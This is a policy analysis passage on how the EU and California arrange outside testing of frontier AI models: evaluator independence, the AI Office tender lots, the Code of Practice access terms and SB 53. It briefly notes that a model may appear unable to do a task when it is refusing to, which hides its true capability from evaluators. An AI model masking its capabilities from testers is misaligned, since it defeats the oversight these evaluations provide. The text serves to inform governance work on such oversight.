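The contract falls within the 12 months, so the Commission has to take it into account, but it does not have to reject the laboratory. The Commission would probably worry much less about a single payment of €50,000 to a laboratory with an annual budget of €3 million than about a contract that paid half the staff. It would also want to know whether the provider could block publication of the study, and whether anyone on the team is applying for a job with the provider. If the laboratory still uses computing credits from the provider, these might count as shared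 resources, and the laboratory would be wise to give them up first.

A contract with a rival company would also count, but the concern would be that the laboratory might gain from a bad result. If the contract had ended 13 months ago, the Commission could ignore it or choose to consider it, since the 12-month period is only a minimum.

Security may be the harder requirement for a university to meet. Before appointing the laboratory, the Commission has to assess whether the laboratory has information-security protocols or access to someone else's. The Regulation sets no technical standard, so the evidence needed would presumably depend on what the laboratory will handle. For tests run through a programming interface, the laboratory might only need to show that named staff alone hold the access keys and that the results stay on encrypted machines.

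Weights need much stronger protection, because anyone who copied them could run the model without the provider's safeguards. A laboratory holding the weights would need at least computers cut off from the university network, a short list of people with access, a record of what those people do and a plan for handling a breach. University departments, with their visitors, students and shared servers, are seldom set up this way. The laboratory could instead borrow a secure facility or ask to work on the provider's own systems, and the Regulation allows for "internal access".

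The laboratory would also have to delete the data once it no longer needed them, under a confidentiality rule in the AI Act that the Regulation extends to experts. Academics normally keep their data so that others can check the results, but here only the Commission and the provider might ever be able to check them.

### The €9 million tender

The Commission began buying outside help before it adopted these rules. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a tender notice that shares its name with the law, divides the work into six contracts, or "lots". The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* put the total at €9.08 million. By July 2025 the estimate had risen to €9.33 million, according to licitatia.ro's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a copy of the notice on a Romanian tender site.

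Announcements by three of the contractors identify the winners of two lots and one subcontractor on a third. The announcements are FAR.AI Staff's *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), a notice by SecureBio (2026) and Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026). The budgets in the table come from *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a LessWrong forum post that urged safety organisations to bid.

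| Lot | Budget (€ million) | Contractors named in the three announcements |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk | 1.8 | FAR.AI (lead), SecureBio, SaferAI; subcontractors GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp |
| 2. Cyber offence | 2.0 | None |
| 3. Loss of control | 1.8 | None |
| 4. Harmful manipulation | 1.2 | FAR.AI, as a subcontractor for red teaming |
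| 5. Sociotechnical risk, such as discrimination | 1.2 | Technopolis Group, with TNO, Algorithm Audit, Wik-Consult, Spark, and academics from Leiden and Oxford |
| 6. Software for testing AI agents | 1.08 | None |

Only two of the 13 institutions named in the announcements, Leiden and Oxford, are universities. Both supply individual academics to the sociotechnical lot, and neither leads a consortium. Universities may have done better in the lots whose winners are missing from the table. But the work does not suit them very well, because the Commission wants regular briefings, urgent jobs on demand, and new tests that remain private to it. A young researcher who spends three years on this may have little to publish.

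The CBRN consortium will start by holding workshops with the AI Office to work out how an AI model could contribute to an attack, and at what point its help would become unacceptable. One scenario might involve someone with basic laboratory training who keeps failing to grow a dangerous virus. The consortium would identify the steps where a model could help, then choose or write tests for those steps. It also has to produce a standard procedure for reporting the results, run red-teaming exercises on frontier models, and brief the Commission on new models and incidents.

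SecureBio will supply existing biological tests, including its Virology Capabilities Test, and write new ones where there are gaps. It will also have human experts take tests, so the Commission can compare a model's score with theirs. Because test scores don't show whether a model would make a difference in a real laboratory, the tender also covers "uplift studies", which compare how well people do a task with and without a model's help. SecureBio had already won a contract for biological tests from CAISI in the United States, so the American and European governments are partly relying on the same specialists.

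The sociotechnical project began in January 2026 and runs to the end of 2028. According to Technopolis Group, its team will produce a method for modelling these risks, a technical toolkit for checking compliance, and regular monitoring reports. Technopolis previously helped the AI Office prepare the Code of Practice.

The contracts are small for the amount of work involved. If the CBRN consortium received the full €1.8 million, its six organisations would share €600,000 a year, an average of €100,000 each. A leading AI company may pay a single specialist more than the consortium's annual budget.

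It is less clear whether the contractors may carry out a formal evaluation under Article 92. The tender notice cites that article, and the Regulation allows the Commission to appoint experts through procurement. But FAR.AI and Technopolis announced their contracts in February 2026, five months before the Commission adopted the Regulation. Before a contractor tests a model in a case that could end in a fine, the Commission would be wise to apply the new criteria on independence and security, including the check for contracts with AI companies in the previous year.

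### Contractors with links to the panel

At least two organisations in the CBRN consortium have links to the scientific panel. The European Commission lists as members Adam Gleave, co-founder of FAR.AI, and Markus Anderljung, who has led policy research at GovAI. Oxford also has people on the panel and in the Technopolis team, but sharing a large university is a much weaker connection.

None of this breaks the panel's main rule on independence, which concerns ties to AI providers. But paid work for the Commission creates a different kind of interest. A panel member might recommend the type of test that their own organisation sells, have to judge the quality of a test that it ran, or vote for an alert that leads to more work for the organisation. They might do this in good faith, since people tend to think highly of methods they helped to develop.

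The rules deal with such cases mainly through disclosure. Panel members publish their interests, and Article 68 (reproduced in *AI Act Documents*) requires the AI Office to "actively manage and prevent potential conflicts of interest". Regulation 2026/1755 adds no specific rule for a panel member whose employer works for the Commission.

For most panel tasks, the Commission can avoid conflicts of interest by choosing a rapporteur and contributors who have no stake in the contract. Alerts are harder to handle, because a member who steps aside is in effect voting against the alert. If several specialists in biological risk had to step aside, the panel might find it hardest to issue an alert on the subject those specialists know best.

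### What the Future of Life Institute wanted changed

The Future of Life Institute commented on the draft Regulation in April 2026. It supported the broad access powers, the rule on logging and the power to act urgently, and all three are in the final text. It also made seven recommendations, but the Commission adopted little of their content.

Uuk's most detailed criticism was that the draft's rules on independence were weaker than those of comparable EU agencies. The European Medicines Agency restricts experts who have worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years, and the European Food Safety Authority asks its experts to declare their interests from the previous five years. He also objected to the draft's focus on formal contracts, because a researcher can depend on a company for research funding, computing access or a seat on an advisory board.

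Uuk acknowledged that strict rules would exclude many of the few people who can do the work, so he proposed phasing them in. Until 2 August 2028, past ties to a provider would not restrict an expert. After that, a conflict of interest with any provider of general-purpose models in the previous 12 months would automatically exclude the expert. Under his plan, the university laboratory in the example could work for the Commission today but not in late 2028.

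The Commission kept its case-by-case approach. This is reasonable while qualified evaluators are scarce, but it leaves the decision to officials who badly need evaluators and may be tempted to overlook a tie.

The final text partly meets two of Uuk's requests. Experts now have to declare their interests, but Uuk also wanted the Commission to publish evaluators' declarations, which the Regulation does not explicitly require. The Commission can dismiss an expert whose independence is in serious doubt, though Uuk wanted dismissal to be compulsory.

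He also wanted to bar evaluators from working for a provider for 12 months after their appointment, because they might go easy on a future employer. The Regulation contains no such restriction, though it does require outside specialists who read the Commission's file for a provider to report any job they take with that provider or a competitor during the investigation or the following three years.

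Uuk asked for an explicit right to test a model both with its safeguards and in a version from before the developer applied them. An evaluator who sees only the finished product may think the model can't do a task when it is refusing to. The Regulation does not mention such earlier versions, but its ban on constraints that impede an evaluation gives the Commission a decent argument for demanding them. The Regulation also sets no minimum length for an evaluation, although Uuk reported that evaluators broadly agree that more time with a model makes their work more thorough.

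The Commission did not adopt his recommendations on periodic penalties or on protecting the identity of companies that complain about a provider. It also did not clarify that its urgent powers cover models already on sale, or extend those powers to the period after proceedings have begun.

Uuk also asked the Commission to publish a summary of each evaluation and to let independent researchers submit evidence during proceedings. The final text provides for neither. A university group that found a serious flaw in an evaluated model could still write to the AI Office, but it would have no formal right to a hearing and might never learn whether the official evaluators had found it too.

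## Academics as authors of the EU Code of Practice

The Commission chooses the experts when it tests a model, but a company chooses the outsiders it brings in to test its own model, under terms set out in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Code, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, describes steps a provider can take to meet its duties under the AI Act. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is the only one that concerns models with systemic risk, and it contains the provisions on external evaluators.

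Thirteen outside experts, most of them academics, wrote the Code, and the AI Office now checks most of the leading providers against it. The scientific panel, by contrast, can advise and warn the Office.

### The chairs and their working groups

The AI Office began the drafting on 30 September 2024 with an online meeting of nearly 1,000 people from AI companies, other industries, universities and civil society, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). Four working groups discussed the drafts. The AI Office selected their chairs and vice-chairs, who also wrote the drafts. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists the selection criteria: expertise, experience, gender and geographic diversity, and independence, "including absence of financial interests".

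The affiliations below come from the biographies that the European Commission issued at the start.

| Working group | Chairs | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver (ELLIS Alicante Foundation), Alexander Peukert (Goethe University Frankfurt) | Rishi Bommasani (Stanford), Céline Castets-Renard (Ottawa) |
| 2. Risk identification and assessment, including evaluations | Matthias Samwald (Medical University of Vienna) | Marta Ziosi (Oxford), Alexander Zacherl (independent) |
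| 3. Technical risk mitigation | Yoshua Bengio (Montréal) | Daniel Privitera (KIRA Center), Nitarshan Rajkumar (Cambridge) |
| 4. Companies' internal risk management and governance | Marietje Schaake (Stanford) | Markus Anderljung (Center for a New American Security), Anka Reuel (Stanford) |

Nine of the Code's 13 chairs and vice-chairs worked or studied at a university, including Bommasani, Schaake and Reuel at Stanford. Bommasani, who studies the societal impact of general-purpose models, worked on transparency. Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, led the governance group, and Reuel was a doctoral student working on technical AI governance. Two of the 13 had some experience of government testing. Rajkumar had co-founded the UK's AI Safety Institute, and Zacherl, who had earlier worked at DeepMind, had helped build its research team.

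The chairs published the first draft on 14 November 2024 and gave participants two weeks to comment. The second draft came out on 19 December, with comments due by 15 January, and the third on 11 March 2025, with comments due by the end of that month. A company with a policy department can keep up with this timetable much more easily than a small charity or a professor in the middle of term. The opening consultation received 427 submissions, and surveys on the first two drafts received 354 and 336 responses.

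Providers also met separately with the chairs. The first meeting was on 23 October 2024, according to the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024), three weeks before the first draft came out.

### How the duty to use outside evaluators changed

*Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (Soder and Oueslati, 2025) describes the duty to have outsiders test a model before release as arguably the most contentious measure in the Code.

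The first draft would have required providers to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for instance by the AI Office and suitable third parties, according to The Decoder. In submissions on the drafts, industry respondents then objected to the terms proposed for evaluators, which included enough time, engineering support, computing budgets and "non-restrictive" access. Companies were used to admitting a few selected assessors under strict security and confidentiality rules, and wanted the Code to recognise a range of approaches.

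The third draft was more favorable to the companies. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025) reported that the draft narrowed the provisions on third-party evaluation and gave providers a grace period until November 2025. The draft also dropped the key performance indicators that had accompanied earlier commitments.

Nine days later, Soder, of the think tank Interface, and Oueslati, of The Future Society, published their case for a stricter rule, under which external assessment would be the default and a provider would be exempt only if it had searched for four weeks and found nobody qualified. They argued that testing a general-purpose model leaves much to the tester's discretion, so a company that tests only its own work has many ways to skew the result. They pointed out that EU law already requires outside assessment of syringes and boilers, and yearly audits of very large online platforms. They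 also argued that independent test results would help start-ups judge the large companies' models they build on. A car manufacturer can make its suppliers produce certificates, but a start-up usually has to take what it is offered.

The final text has no grace period. It makes external evaluation the default but exempts a provider that searches adequately and fails to find an evaluator. It gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of an adequate search. The advocates of a strict rule got most of what they had asked for, though this doesn't prove that the chairs took the idea from Soder and Oueslati.

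### What the final text requires

A provider must carry out a full risk assessment at least before putting a model with systemic risk on the market. For this assessment, the *Safety & Security Chapter*, in the Future of Life Institute's web edition, requires the provider to evaluate the model itself and to ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" also do so. The evaluations cover every systemic risk the provider has identified, which always include CBRN risk, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

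One of the Code's two exceptions to its requirement for independent external evaluation applies when a provider has looked for qualified evaluators but failed to appoint any. The provider must have started looking early, and it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

The other exception is for a "similarly safe or safer" model. The provider compares the new model with an older one whose risks it has no reason to consider unacceptable. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, create no materially different risk scenario and have no known differences that would materially increase the risk. A smaller, cheaper version of an existing product would often qualify. Any model that was on the market before the Code came out can serve as the comparison, even if no outsider tested it, provided the provider knows enough about it.

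The comparison also allows for minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk. A series of small updates, each compared with the one before, could therefore make a model quite different from the version that outsiders last examined. Each update would need its own full assessment and report to the AI Office before it could serve as the next comparison, so the Office could notice the cumulative change if it read the reports together.

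Evaluators get different terms before and after release.

| | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets in | Evaluators the provider appoints | An "adequate number", chosen under criteria the provider publishes |
| Model versions | Adequate access, including, as appropriate, the version with the fewest safeguards | The most capable version on sale and its counterpart with the fewest safeguards |
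| Inner workings | As appropriate: activations, gradients, logits and chains of thought | Chains of thought, if available |
| Time | Enough to design, run and analyse the tests; at least 20 business days suits most cases | No period given |
| Resources | Adequate computing budget and engineering support | Free access |
| Use of evaluators' test data | Provider may not store or analyse it without permission | Provider may use results only to assess and reduce systemic risk, and may not train on the data without permission |
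| Publication | Evaluator keeps control, within confidentiality agreements | Provider may delay it by no more than 30 business days, except in exceptional cases |

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a prompt, and gradients show how a small change in each weight would alter the result. Logits are the model's raw scores for each possible next token. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

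The words "adequate" and "as appropriate" leave companies considerable discretion. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) criticises the Code for not specifying what appropriate access means in practice. It reports that external evaluators usually get days, not weeks. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Code gives 20 business days as an example, not a minimum, so a shorter period is not necessarily a breach, but a week is far less than its authors thought suitable for most tests.

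Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for evaluators. At the first, evaluators can only send prompts and read the answers, and they get minimal information about the model. This might be enough for a minor update. The second level, for models with significantly better capabilities, adds limited access to the model's internals and substantial information about the model. The third, for a large jump in capability or a release that depends on the test results, gives full access, including the ability to retrain the model. Charnock and colleagues expect deeper access to reduce false negatives, in which evaluators miss a dangerous ability. Deeper access also carries risks for the company, since someone with the model's output probabilities can work out details of its design.

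After release, the provider promises not to take "legal or technical retaliation" against evaluators for their testing or for publishing what they find. Cutting off an evaluator's account would presumably be technical retaliation. In return, evaluators must not intentionally disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the provider's procedure for disclosing flaws.

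This promise is in the rules on monitoring a model after release. The appendix on testing before release has no equivalent, so pre-release evaluators have to rely on their contracts. The promise also seems to protect only evaluators whom the provider has admitted. A student who tests the public product uninvited would need a broader safe harbour, meaning a promise or law that protects good-faith researchers from lawsuits and account bans. Researchers have proposed several such safe harbours.

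### Legal weight and signatories

Signing the Code is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that it is an adequate way for providers to show compliance with the AI Act, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission offers signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than if they proved compliance in other ways. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

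Adherence to the Code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act, according to the first objective in the official text of the safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*). The Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) explains that compliance with a harmonised standard, which Europe's standards bodies write, should create a presumption of conformity, meaning that the AI Office would start by assuming the provider was complying. If a provider follows the Code instead, the AI Office can accept that as good evidence of compliance and still ask for more evidence.

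A signatory that never looks for an external evaluator breaks a voluntary commitment, but the fines are for breaches of the Act. The company must still justify any failure to use external evaluators. It does this in its Model Report, the safety report it must give the AI Office by the time the model goes on sale. A poor justification would weaken the evidence the company planned to rely on.

About 26 companies signed at the start, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). By September 2026, the European Commission's list had 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Accexible, which was on the list in April, was no longer on it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets its duties on transparency and copyright.

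Meta declined to sign, and neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba was on the September list of signatories. The Act still applies to all three if they sell general-purpose models in the EU, but the Code's terms for evaluators do not bind them. For example, a researcher could not hold Meta to the 30-day limit on delaying publication.

### What a university evaluator would have to show

The Code requires external evaluators to have significant expertise in the risk, skill and experience in testing models, and suitable information-security protocols. They must also agree to protect any commercial secrets they need to access for the work. For evaluation teams in general, the Code gives examples of relevant backgrounds: a PhD or recognised publications, having designed a published test that others use, or three years of directly relevant work.

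Evaluators must also be independent, which the Code defines as having no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the provider and being free to reach their own conclusions.

The AI Office decided that these tests needed more detail. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to an online workshop on qualifications and independence, planned for 15 July. Applicants needed a record of high-quality evaluations, prominent work on how to govern them, or both. Members of the Office's Network of Evaluators, which grew out of earlier workshops, could apply with less paperwork if they had a particular focus on the subject. Professional evaluators are an obvious group to consult, but they also have an interest in requirements that they already meet. The workshop did not cover the scientific panel or the evaluators that the Commission itself appoints, who have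 their own rules.

A university group that wants to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon would do best to recruit both virologists and computer scientists. A widely published virologist knows the subject but may never have tested a language model, while a computer science department is likely to know how to test models but lack the subject knowledge. A test the group had already published would be good evidence that the combination works.

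The group would face much the same security difficulties as a university laboratory that tests for the Commission. The Code also requires background checks on contractors who might be able to read or alter the weights of an unreleased model.

Independence is the least certain requirement. The Code's definition has no financial threshold and, unlike the Commission's rules for its own evaluators, sets no period for checking past contracts. A professor who spends one day a week at the company would be a hard case, so the group would be wise to leave that person out of the evaluation. The group should also publish its conflict-of-interest policy and refuse any contract that lets the company rewrite the group's conclusions, because the definition mentions both kinds of safeguard.

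Twenty business days is a short time to write new tests, recruit human participants and obtain ethical approval, so the group would have to do most of that work before the model arrives, possibly with no guarantee that a company will ever ask for its help.

Even a group that meets every requirement depends on the provider to choose it. The provider must use the qualification criteria to explain its choice to the AI Office, but it does not have to pick the candidate most likely to find a problem.

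### The dispute over influence

Rights groups and organisations that monitor lobbying complained that providers had privileged influence over the Code, and the way the chairs and the AI Office organised the work gave grounds for the complaint. Providers had dedicated workshops with the chairs in every drafting round, besides the meetings open to all participants, and the first draft drew on one of these workshops and on the public consultation, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024).

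The Commission replied that providers are the ones who have to follow the Code. It also promised to make these discussions transparent, for example by giving minutes to all plenary participants. Most of the text already existed by the last round. For that round, the chairs planned extra workshops for civil society and for companies that build on others' models, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025).

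When the final Code came out, Commissioner Virkkunen described it as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs", in a statement quoted by IAPP. Her wording lent some support to the critics' complaint about privileged influence. Stakeholders can include charities and academics, but she was inviting model providers to sign. The chairs' statement on the safety chapter mentions feedback from providers, civil society and independent experts, and "difficult trade-offs", but does not address the complaint.

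The drafts offer some evidence for the complaint. The performance indicators disappeared, and the "non-restrictive" access that industry had objected to became "adequate" access. Industry had also objected to assessing every six months whether a company's safety framework was adequate and whether the company was following it, and the final text normally requires this assessment yearly. Safety commitments fell from 16 in the third draft to ten, though some of that may be tidying.

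It is harder to show that private meetings caused any of these changes. The chairs were also reading hundreds of submissions, some of which asked for the same things. They cautioned in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that they might have left a passage alone because they had not got to it yet. Tracing a change to a workshop would require comparing the minutes with successive drafts. Companies fought hardest against the measure on external evaluation and lost the main point, since external evaluation stayed in the Code as the default, along with free access after release and the ban on retaliation.

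Industry made the opposite complaint, that the drafters had gone beyond the Act. In its submissions, it cited Recital 114, under which a provider may test a model internally or externally, as appropriate. It also argued that few outsiders are qualified to assess systemic risks, and that compulsory external testing would use up scarce safety resources for an uncertain benefit.

The companies have a good argument from the wording of the Act, because a recital that permits either kind of testing is a weak basis for requiring both. The Commission can reply that the Code is voluntary and that a provider may comply by other means, as Meta must. That reply is less convincing if signatories do get easier treatment, and Bertuzzi reported that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The shortage of evaluators is a weaker objection, because the Code makes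 an exception for companies that search for an evaluator and fail to find one.

The chairs' position on the Act's scope also suggests that they did not want to regulate as much as possible. They wrote the safety chapter assuming it would apply to only 5 to 15 providers. In their statement, they warned that hundreds of models might exceed the Act's compute threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to raise the threshold or make it easier for companies to contest their classification.

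They also left the most important judgement to the companies. Each provider defines its own risk tiers and decides which risks are acceptable, provided it justifies the decision. This may have been the best anyone could do, given how little scientific agreement on frontier AI risks was later found in a paper led by Ziosi, one of the vice-chairs. But the AI Office now has to judge each company's reasons case by case, which takes expertise it is short of.

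In their statement, the chairs asked the Commission for a safety unit of 100 people (more than twice the unit's size in 2026), a confidential channel for whistleblowers, a team to follow technical developments, and a review of the Code about every two years. The Commission was not obliged to act on any of these requests.

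## The Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie report and California's frontier AI law

Rishi Bommasani and Anka Reuel of Stanford worked on a report for the governor of California while they were helping to draft the EU Code. The Code contains commitments for companies to sign, whereas the California report sets out principles for the legislature to turn into law. The law that followed, SB 53, keeps much of the report's advice on disclosure but very little of it on outside testing.

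### A veto and a request

In 2024 California's legislature passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training a model, be able to shut the model down, and submit to outside audits, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe and set up a new state agency to oversee developers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do.

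On 29 September 2024, he asked three people to help provide one, according to the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models' *Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2024). They were Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI; Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing and data science at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. They brought in scholars from their own institutions, and the report's 23 authors included 14 from Stanford, five from Berkeley and four from Carnegie. Bommasani and Carnegie's Scott Singer were the lead writers.

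Twenty-four outside experts reviewed the draft. Three of them, Yoshua Bengio, Miles Brundage and Markus Anderljung, now sit on the EU's scientific panel. The group published the draft on 18 March 2025 and gave the public three weeks to comment. It received more than 60 submissions, with at least a quarter each from universities, industry and civil society. It published the final version on 17 June.

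### Making policy on incomplete evidence

Newsom's objection to SB 1047 was about evidence, and Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) start with the same issue in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Drawing on an international scientific report that Bengio led, they explain that a government that acts on thin evidence may impose measures that turn out to be useless, but if it waits, a sudden jump in capabilities may leave it no time to act.

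Scams, child sexual abuse imagery, bias and breaches of privacy have already hurt people. The evidence is much weaker, but growing, for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Experts looking at the same evidence disagree about when these will cause serious harm, with estimates ranging from a few months to several decades away.

The group first proposes accepting more kinds of evidence. The science of testing AI is too young to rely on randomised trials, as medicine can, so the group would also use simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with other industries. They point out that people can predict the damage from a nuclear weapon without watching one explode. They also want legislators to ask about "marginal risk", the harm a model adds beyond what someone could already do with, say, a search engine.

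Their second answer is to pass laws that produce evidence. For example, if companies must report accidents, the state learns how often they happen, and legislators can use that information to write better rules.

This is a good argument for requiring companies to disclose information. It is less helpful for deciding how to act on the disclosures, because the group doesn't say how much evidence a state should have before ordering a company to delay or withdraw a model. Jonathan Mehta Stein, chair of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, an advocacy group, made a similar complaint about the draft. He told CalMatters that the draft mainly urged the state to wait and see, and that this could slow bills aimed at already documented harms.

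### Tobacco, oil and the internet

The report's historical cases concern industries that knew more about their products than the public did. Tobacco companies confirmed the dangers of smoking in their own research while paying for public statements that stressed uncertainty. Federal regulation in 1966 required a single cautious line on each packet and overrode stronger state efforts. Lawsuits made the companies' evidence public. In 1998 the four largest companies settled with 52 state and territory attorneys general, at an estimated cost of $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years.

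Oil companies had similar knowledge about the climate. Researchers warned the American Petroleum Institute in 1968 about melting ice caps and rising seas, and scientists at ExxonMobil later modelled global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy. ExxonMobil publicly called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that independent assessment could have given governments the evidence to act sooner.

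The oil case only partly supports that conclusion. According to the same account, the companies' findings agreed with what academics had worked out independently, so governments already had good outside evidence and still did little. The conclusion may hold better for AI, since academics can simulate the atmosphere without an oil company's help but need the developer's help to study an unreleased AI model.

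The internet case is about timing. The internet's designers built it for a small community whose members trusted one another, although researchers were already calling for better security in the 1970s. In 1988 a graduate student released a program meant to count the machines on the network, and within a day it had disrupted or infected 5% to 10% of them. By then the insecure design was very hard to change.

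The group also cites pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts as more encouraging examples. In a 1984 poll, 65% of Americans opposed laws requiring seat belt use, but few people object today. A state can inspect the buildings and cars within its borders, but the group admits that software is harder to contain.

Some commenters on the draft thought the comparison with tobacco was unfair, because AI companies publish safety reports and invite outsiders to test their models. In the final text, the group states that it is not attributing tobacco companies' motives to AI companies. This seems right, and the argument for disclosure doesn't depend on bad motives, because a company can honestly believe its product is safe and still be wrong.

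### What the group proposed

The group wanted companies to publish more about how they acquire training data, manage risks, protect model weights and test models before release, and about how people use the models afterwards. If outsiders had tested a model, the group wanted the public to know how much time and access they had, whether the company paid them, and whether a contract restricted what they could disclose. A supervisor has to ask nearly the same questions about any outside expert.

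Bommasani and colleagues distinguish testing by a company's own staff and contractors from testing by third parties, who have no commercial or contractual ties to the company. By this definition, an evaluator that a company hires under the EU Code is a contractor, even if its conclusions are independent. Bommasani and colleagues expect third parties to find problems that staff and contractors miss, because third parties number in the thousands, come from many more backgrounds and have no client to please.

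Many companies' terms of service prohibit the kind of testing that safety researchers do, which puts true third parties at legal risk. The group therefore proposed a safe harbour from lawsuits and account bans, which more than 350 researchers and advocates had requested in an open letter in March 2024. It also called for a system to share researchers' findings with all affected companies, because a technique that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's.

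On whistleblower protection, the group mostly set out choices rather than recommendations. One is whether to protect contractors as well as employees, which would improve accountability but cost companies more. Another is which disclosures to protect. A statute that covers only illegal acts would not protect an employee who reported that a company had released a model without following its own safety policy, if the company had broken no law. The group suggested that policymakers consider protecting a wider range of disclosures.

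The report's proposals on incident reporting borrow from aviation and cybersecurity. Developers would have to report serious incidents, and users could report them voluntarily. The state would begin with a narrow definition of an incident, so that important reports weren't lost among trivial ones, and widen the definition as it learned more. The group warned that even compulsory systems miss many incidents, as studies of reactions to vaccines had found.

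The group thought the state might exempt developers from compulsory incident reporting if they had tested their models thoroughly and published a summary of the results. This suggestion is less convincing, because an incident report is most useful when it reveals something the tests missed.

The report compares four ways to decide which companies a law should cover: the size of the company, the cost of training, the model's performance in tests, and its effect on society, such as the number of users. The group advised against ordinary measures of company size, because a small firm can build a very influential model and a large one may only be experimenting with AI. Training compute is easy to estimate in advance but a poor guide to risk, so it should serve at most as a first filter. Test results and social impact are closer to what legislators care about, but there is no agreed way to measure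 them. The group also said states should be able to change both the type of threshold and the number.

### What critics of the draft achieved

The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, liked the draft but wanted more detail. It argued that a summary rating such as "medium risk" is of little use because tests are often flawed even when a company acts in good faith. It said companies should publish enough for independent experts to repeat the tests, and should explain how they decide that a model is safe enough to release. It suggested that they might also update their reports at regular intervals as well as with each major release.

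The Center's most important criticism was that the draft encouraged outsiders to test models but left out third-party tests before release, when finding a problem can still prevent harm. It asked the group to consider how to encourage companies to give qualified evaluators early access. It also warned that compulsory disclosure might conflict with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to force people to speak.

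The final report adds a passage on the First Amendment, which advises legislators to ask for factual, uncontroversial information and to keep the burden on companies reasonable. The report also says more about safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough, and about whistleblowers who are not employees. The group summarised the comments without naming anyone, so it is hard to tell which critic prompted which change.

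The Center had less success on testing before release. The final text calls for companies to disclose the terms on which outsiders tested a model, but its proposals on third-party assessment still focus on safe harbours and the handling of flaws. The three leaders went further a few weeks later in a *Science* paper written with 17 other scholars. Bommasani explained in Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025) that governments could encourage companies to have outsiders test their models before release and to publish the results.

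Other critics wanted firmer recommendations. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had supported SB 1047, told CalMatters that the draft was progress but that he wanted specific duties and regulations. The group kept its original approach, and the final report takes no position on any bill. It adds evidence of risk that emerged after the draft, including Anthropic's decision to add safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

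### The authors' commercial ties

Fei-Fei Li, one of the three people the governor chose, had been chief AI scientist at Google Cloud, as CalMatters mentioned in its article on the draft. In 2024 she co-founded the AI start-up World Labs. A founder might reasonably prefer disclosure rules to SB 1047's shutdown requirements and release bans, so the report's readers had an interest in knowing about her role in the company.

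The report states that its contributors acted independently and did not speak for their institutions. This makes clear that Stanford and Berkeley had not endorsed the text, but it doesn't cover the contributors' personal finances, and the report has no declaration of commercial interests. A footnote does disclose an intellectual interest, as some of the report's authors also wrote the federal advisory committee's recommendation that the section on incident reporting builds on.

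Members of the EU's scientific panel must publish their interests and may not work for an AI provider, so the head of an AI start-up could probably not have joined. The case for a similar ban in California was weaker, because a one-off report matters less than a two-year post with the power to send formal warnings, and a ban might have excluded several of the state's best-known computer scientists. But publishing declarations of interest would have taken little effort.

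The report's text shows little sign that commercial interests shaped the advice. The report had 23 authors and 24 reviewers, so no single person could easily have controlled it, and the group asked for more outside scrutiny of AI companies than the legislature was willing to require.

### From report to statute

Wiener already had a narrower bill, SB 53, before the legislature when the draft report came out, and he began adding the group's recommendations to it. At a hearing whose transcript CalMatters published, he said that after the veto he needed to be sure the governor's administration would support the new bill. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after asking for the report, and presented it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

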